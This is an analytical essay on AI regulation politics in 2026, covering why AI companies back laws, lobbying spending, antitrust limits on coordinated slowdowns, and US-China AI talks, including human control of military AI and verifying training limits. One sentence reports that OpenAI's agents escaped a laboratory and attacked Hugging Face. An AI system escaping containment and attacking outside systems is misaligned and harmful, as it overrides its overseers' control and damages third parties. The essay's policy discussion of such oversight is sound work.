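The neutral expert catches twice as many real dangers as the industry's friend. But his recommendation leaves the legislator 63 per cent sure that the danger is real, which is never enough to change her vote. The industry's friend misses most dangers, but when he recommends the law, she votes for it.

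A company's endorsement of a law counts for as much as the industry friend's only if the law would hurt the company when AI is safe. If the company would gain even then, senators should treat its support much like the campaigner's, however much the company knows.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how a company can gain from regulation of its own industry. In his example, some American towns banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to keep the ban in place because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

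Yandle's theory also helps predict what form a rule will take. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, whatever coal they burned. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to take away the advantage of cleaner western coal, which a simple cap on emissions would not have done.

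For AI, the important distinction is between costs that are the same for every developer and costs that grow with a developer's business. Suppose a law requires safety paperwork and audits that cost $20 million a year whatever a company's size. A company with $40 billion in revenue pays 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A company with $100 million pays 20 per cent, and if it was making a 10 per cent profit before the law, it now loses $10 million a year.

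Suppose the law instead makes every developer wait 60 days before selling a new model, and that a new model brings in a fifth of each company's annual revenue. Each company would lose about 3.3 per cent of its annual revenue, or $1.3 billion for the large one and $3.3 million for the small one. The large company would much prefer the audits, and the small one would prefer the delay.

Exemptions for small companies greatly affect how much of a company's revenue compliance could take up. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, where compliance costs of $20 million would be 4 per cent. The FRONTIER Act's audits could apply to a laboratory earning just over $50 million, for which the same costs would be nearly 40 per cent of revenue. But the audits would apply only if the laboratory was also spending about $333 million a year on AI, so it could presumably afford them.

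### Which requests would cost the leaders most

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned his appeal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas most of the industry has lobbied for a single national standard. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and, as Newsweek reported, a crackdown on distillation.

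| Request | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever training or internal use of a new model begins | The smallest companies covered, because the cost is mostly fixed |
| Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Companies that release models often, including Anthropic |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Companies that don't have them yet, such as Meta |
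| A wait before a much better model may help to build its successor | The leaders, whose newest models speed up research most |
| No training or release of models whose safety lags behind their abilities | Companies that have invested least in safety |
| Export controls and limits on distillation | Nvidia, Chinese developers and others who are catching up |

The proposals at the two ends of this table give the most reason for suspicion. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks, and export controls that hold back its Chinese rivals would cost it nothing directly. In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic and that he wanted the government to require everyone to run the tests Anthropic had already adopted. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine, but not strong enough to make him delay selling shares in the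 company.

The wait before a new model may work on its successor, which Amodei added to his requests in November, doesn't fit that argument well. He suggests 60 to 90 days. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did up to late 2025, mostly with AI's help, so Anthropic has a lot to lose from waiting. Companies that lag behind might be exempt until they caught up. Anthropic may still expect to keep its lead under a rule that slows everybody, but of all Amodei's requests, this is the best evidence that he believes in the danger.

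Amodei has also accepted some sacrifices in advance of regulation. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

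These costs are real but easy to reverse, and investors don't seem to have minded them. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Meta planned to spend another $65 million, mostly on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which Brad Carson founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Together, Leading the Future and Meta had raised or set aside more than nine times what Anthropic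 gave.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. OpenAI welcomed the softened version of the Act while its president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

Spending by AI-focused political groups had mixed results in the early primaries. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who narrowly kept her nomination. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed two Democrats for the House, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Advertisements on both sides mostly discussed other subjects, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Legislators may still learn that writing an AI bill can bring them a well-funded opponent.

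Thomas Massie had this kind of spending in mind when he accused executives of writing their own rules. He was replying to a post in which Amodei promised to push for strong state and federal rules. Amodei had already acknowledged in September that Anthropic had been accused of trying to capture its regulators because it supported regulation. In November he answered that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its beliefs, and that others tend to copy its precautions.

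Massie's charge is partly right. The state laws that passed mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. But the charge would fit better if the industry agreed on what it wanted. The companies have funded opposing sides of the debate, and the larger sums came from people who wanted fewer rules.

### Why they say they need a law

David Sacks has advised the laboratories to slow down without involving Washington. Anthropic's conduct suggests a better reply than the companies usually give. The company waits 14 days, though Amodei thinks everyone should wait at least 60, presumably because a company that waited 60 days alone would fall behind. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

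The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back their products is close to a textbook violation. Good motives are a poor defence, as an engineers' society found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

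On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company), alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and it isn't obvious that executives made one by praising the same essay on the same day. The suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting where rivals discuss release dates.

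Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

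A statute would avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not need to agree on the delay with their rivals. They may also lobby for such a law together, even though they could not legally arrange the same delay themselves. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when its purpose is to hurt a competitor.

### What company support adds and distrust takes away

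AI companies that ask for regulation can get legislators' attention. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called Amy Klobuchar about their bill on the night of the September appeals, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Company support also weakens the argument that rules would cripple American AI, since the leading firms are asking for them. The Senate talks failed anyway. Speaker Johnson said he wanted a summit with the laboratories, and Trump held one that produced a voluntary accord. A president who opposes a law can cite the companies' eagerness to act as a reason not to pass it.

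Most Americans already distrust the executives. Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* (2026) reported that left-wing advocates warned legislators in September against letting billionaires regulate themselves. Trump's allies called the executives' appeals for regulation a ploy. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In Calvert's terms, many people put the companies in the bottom row of the senator's table. Employees who resign, as Jacob Coxon did, are probably more believable, because they give up pay and have no competitors to hold back.

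Distrust of the companies also loses a coalition some Democratic votes. A senator who suspects that the companies wrote a bill has a reason to hold out for a tougher one, and may end up with no law. Supporters can reduce the suspicion by asking for the rules that would burden the leading companies most, such as the waiting period, and by dropping requests that mainly hurt those companies' rivals.

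AI companies can help with enforcement by offering access that no inspector could get quickly by force. Karpf doubts this access will help much. He asks who would pay the embedded evaluators, and he expects them to apply for jobs at the companies they watch, which pay several times as much. The early evidence is mixed. METR published its finding about Anthropic's acceleration and said that the company's August risk report had understated the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei takes as his model, work for the government, and a bank can't choose what they see.

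The companies' support for regulation may not last, since OpenAI has already changed its position more than once. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and its public shareholders may object if a rival gains on it. But once a rule is in force, companies that have paid to comply have a reason to want newcomers to pay too. Such companies, which are the "bootleggers" in Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation because they profit from the rule, would reliably defend an AI law if they were kept from rewriting it.

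## An agreement between the United States and China

The AI companies that asked for regulation in 2026 wanted American law, which can't make a Chinese developer slow down at home. Opponents of restriction make this point more than any other. Trump cancelled the first signing of his AI order for this reason, and it is part of the think tank R Street's case against state AI laws. Some advocates of restriction conclude from the same fact that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, should agree on limits.

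The strength of this argument depends on the restriction. If American developers are six months ahead, a duty to publish a safety framework would take some employees' time but hardly affect the lead. Dario Amodei proposes a 60-day wait before a new model may help build its successor. With three major models a year, the waits would add up to six months, so the lead could disappear within a year if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might not, because they learn partly from American models and want American chips. Amodei wants tighter limits on Chinese access to both, which would protect the lead during the waits.

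An American lead in AI doesn't protect anyone from a Chinese model that criminals misuse. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere. He expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos soon. Even a perfectly enforced American law would therefore remove only part of the danger.

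### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, and achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with talks on climate. That is reasonable for a government that regards the chip controls as a hostile act, since it would be discussing its laboratories' weaknesses with the country trying to hold them back. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

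Trump and Xi discussed AI only lightly when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (quoted in Brookings 2026). The Next Web reported no schedule, working group or signed text. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

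The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to hold another exchange by November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's text announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' texts.

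If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American officials could use a channel like this to tell Beijing that it was an accident and not an act of war. The White House didn't define an incident, however, and by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

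In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

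The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the state news agency's report, describes Xi calling for coordination to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump used the same visit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

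By early December, the talks had produced a dialogue, an alert channel and an understanding about weapons. None of these imposes a new binding restriction on developers in either country. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether Trump could sell a deal at home

The case for Trump as the signatory is that voters and senators are more willing to accept conciliation from a hawk. He fought a trade war with China in 2025, so few people would accuse him of being naive about the country. In an experiment about a dispute with China, Mattes and Weeks found that voters punish a hawk less than a dove for conciliation. Senators of both parties tend to support arms agreements signed by Republican presidents, as they did with the nuclear treaties. If the Democrats have 51 seats in January and all vote in favour, a treaty would need 16 Republicans at full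 attendance. Overriding a veto would take the same number, but senators voting for a treaty would be supporting Trump instead of defying him.

Trump's critics on the right have also been fairly quiet. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) calmly concluded that the Beijing summit had left strategic competition unchanged. But Trump conceded little at the summit, so this mild reaction is weak evidence of how conservatives would respond to a real limit on American AI.

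The main weakness in this case is that Trump doesn't seem to want such a limit. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, and that he said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". After Shenzhen, he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

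Trump's reputation for toughness on China has also become less clear. He called Xi "my friend" in Shenzhen (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and his government licenses sales of Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, to China. A senator who thinks Trump wants a deal with Xi for its own sake would learn little about the deal's merits from his signature, and would look to a colleague with a reputation for being tougher on China.

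Josh Hawley might support an agreement because he wants compulsory testing of frontier models. But he might well oppose one with China, since in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China's. Congress can obstruct cooperation even without voting on a treaty. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on joint work with China without special clearance, and it could put the same restriction on the government centre that tests AI models.

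### How a hawk looks from abroad

A leader must also persuade the other government to accept an agreement. A hawk's unexpected support for one helps him at home but may make the other government harder to persuade. Mattes and Weeks tested this in two experiments, published in 2022, with 2,389 American adults in April 2021 and 2,186 more in May. Both groups read about a hypothetical, tense dispute with Russia over the Arctic in 2027. Some respondents read that the Russian president had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and the others that he preferred diplomacy.

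In the scenario, the Russian president then said he hoped to find common ground and announced that he was closing some of his Arctic bases. The April survey made Russia the stronger power in the region, with nine bases to America's seven, and the May survey reversed the numbers. Within each survey, respondents were randomly assigned to read about a small or a large closure, then said whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some. Mattes and Weeks counted closing some as reciprocating.

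| Stronger in the Arctic | Russia closes | All respondents who would close US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 base of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 bases of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 base of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | 7 bases of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

The dove's advantage was statistically significant except in the third row, where hardly anyone wanted to close American bases regardless of who asked. Even in that case, respondents believed the dove more. In both surveys, after a small closure, they were 31 percentage points more likely to say that a dove wanted peace than to say the same of a hawk. Mattes and Weeks found no evidence that respondents preferred doves because doves looked easier to exploit.

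When an American hawk unexpectedly makes peace, Americans can trust him because they assume he wants the country to be safe. Foreigners may suspect that he is lulling them in order to attack later, since they can't assume he cares about their safety.

Mattes and Weeks expected a large gesture to narrow the gap between hawks and doves, because an insincere leader would be unlikely to close most of their bases. Large closures won more support, but for hawks and doves alike. In the May survey, the gap in perceived sincerity shrank only from 31 points to 28, which could be chance. One plausible reason is that a suspicious person would also expect a trap to look generous. Mattes and Weeks don't rule out that a still larger concession would narrow the gap.

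The respondents were Americans judging a foreign leader, so the results apply most directly to an offer from Xi. The United States is ahead in AI, as it was in the Arctic in the May survey, where the foreign leader's reputation mattered most. Americans who think of Xi as a hawk will probably discount his appeals for joint AI safety, even if they are sincere.

It is less certain how Chinese officials would judge Trump. Mattes and Weeks expected people in non-democracies to be similarly suspicious of hawks, and respondents who resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics reacted much like the rest. But Mattes and Weeks didn't survey anyone in China. If the pattern holds there, Chinese officials would be in the position of respondents on the weaker side in the April survey, who rejected small gestures from both hawks and doves and were moved only by a gesture that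 reversed the balance of power. A token American offer would then fail no matter who made it.

Chips are the offer that would mean most to a country behind in AI. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China had expressed "serious concern" about American restrictions ten days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Singer thinks the United States should refuse to trade chips for safety promises. A good reason to refuse is that China could drop its safety measures later, while the United States couldn't get the chips back.

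### What each side could check

Inspection can make up for some missing trust between governments that want an agreement, but it can't persuade a government that would rather race. For example, a government might score no agreement at 0, an agreement that both sides keep at 3, and an agreement that only it keeps at −5. It should then sign only if it thinks the chance that the other side will comply is above 62.5 per cent, because 3 × 0.625 equals 5 × 0.375. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 5 to 1, the required chance falls to 25 per cent. But a president who expects to win the race, and so scores no agreement at 4, won't sign even if he is certain that the other side will comply.

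Limits on large training runs would be the easiest part of an agreement to check. An H200 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 32,000 of them for 90 days and draw around 45 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size. They can't show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so an agreement would also need inspectors on site or chips that record their own use. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,200 chips over the same period, few enough to hide in an ordinary data centre.

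The United States can check China's finished models more easily than China can check American ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and test them. The American testing centre did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese officials can't do the same with the best American models because the companies that develop them keep the weights secret.

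The two sides could also compare test results without admitting inspectors. Shanghai AI Lab has run evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Singer suggests the two sides share how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. He would keep the methods for extracting sensitive data secret, along with any specialist biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

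The understanding reached in Shenzhen is among the hardest promises to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. Each government will probably keep the promise only to the extent that it fears its own machines. That fear may be strong for nuclear weapons and weaker for drones.

### The four tests in Washington and Beijing

Trump could avoid a Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but that wouldn't give him the power to make OpenAI or Google train more slowly. The export letter he used against Anthropic controls who may have access to a model, and a duty to limit training would almost certainly need an act of Congress. No American law would currently make the companies comply, and a Chinese negotiator has good reason to raise that.

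In China, nobody outside the Communist Party leadership could block an agreement that Xi wanted, and ratification by the legislature's standing committee would be a formality. Who negotiates for him matters more. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, with support from the technology and internet regulators. The first AI session of 2026 took place within the trade talks, which Vice Premier He Lifeng leads. Only Xi has authority over all of these officials and the armed forces, which answer to a party commission he chairs. A limit on training would need the regulators' cooperation, and a limit on weapons would need the military's.

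Judging by his public statements, Xi is the likely sponsor of an agreement. He called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a July conference in Shanghai attended by foreign heads of state, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But China is behind the United States and would gain from slowing it, so his appeals are weak evidence that he sees a danger. A limit on Chinese developers, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, would be much better evidence. Trump's signature would surprise Americans more than Xi's, but Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to keep China in second place.

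China is better equipped than the United States to enforce a rule on its companies. Since August 2023, developers whose chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before releasing them to the Chinese public. Officials use this process mainly to control political content, but they could add tests for dangerous abilities. Americans would worry more about whether the Chinese government would follow the rule itself. Congress held the Reagan administration to the ABM Treaty, and American employees and newspapers regularly expose their government's secrets. China has no opposition or free press to do this, so the United States would need more inspection than China would to be equally confident that the other side was complying.

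For both countries, the weakest point is whether an agreement would last. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and he has withdrawn from the INF Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal. He told Xi in Shenzhen that "As long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs similarly credited the presidents' meetings, calls and letters with keeping relations steady. Xi has no term limit, but an agreement that depends on him could end when he changes his mind or leaves.

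Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thinks the new working-level contacts are an attempt to prolong the calm, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the AI talks still share a channel with the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them, and the truce in the trade war expires on 10 January 2027.
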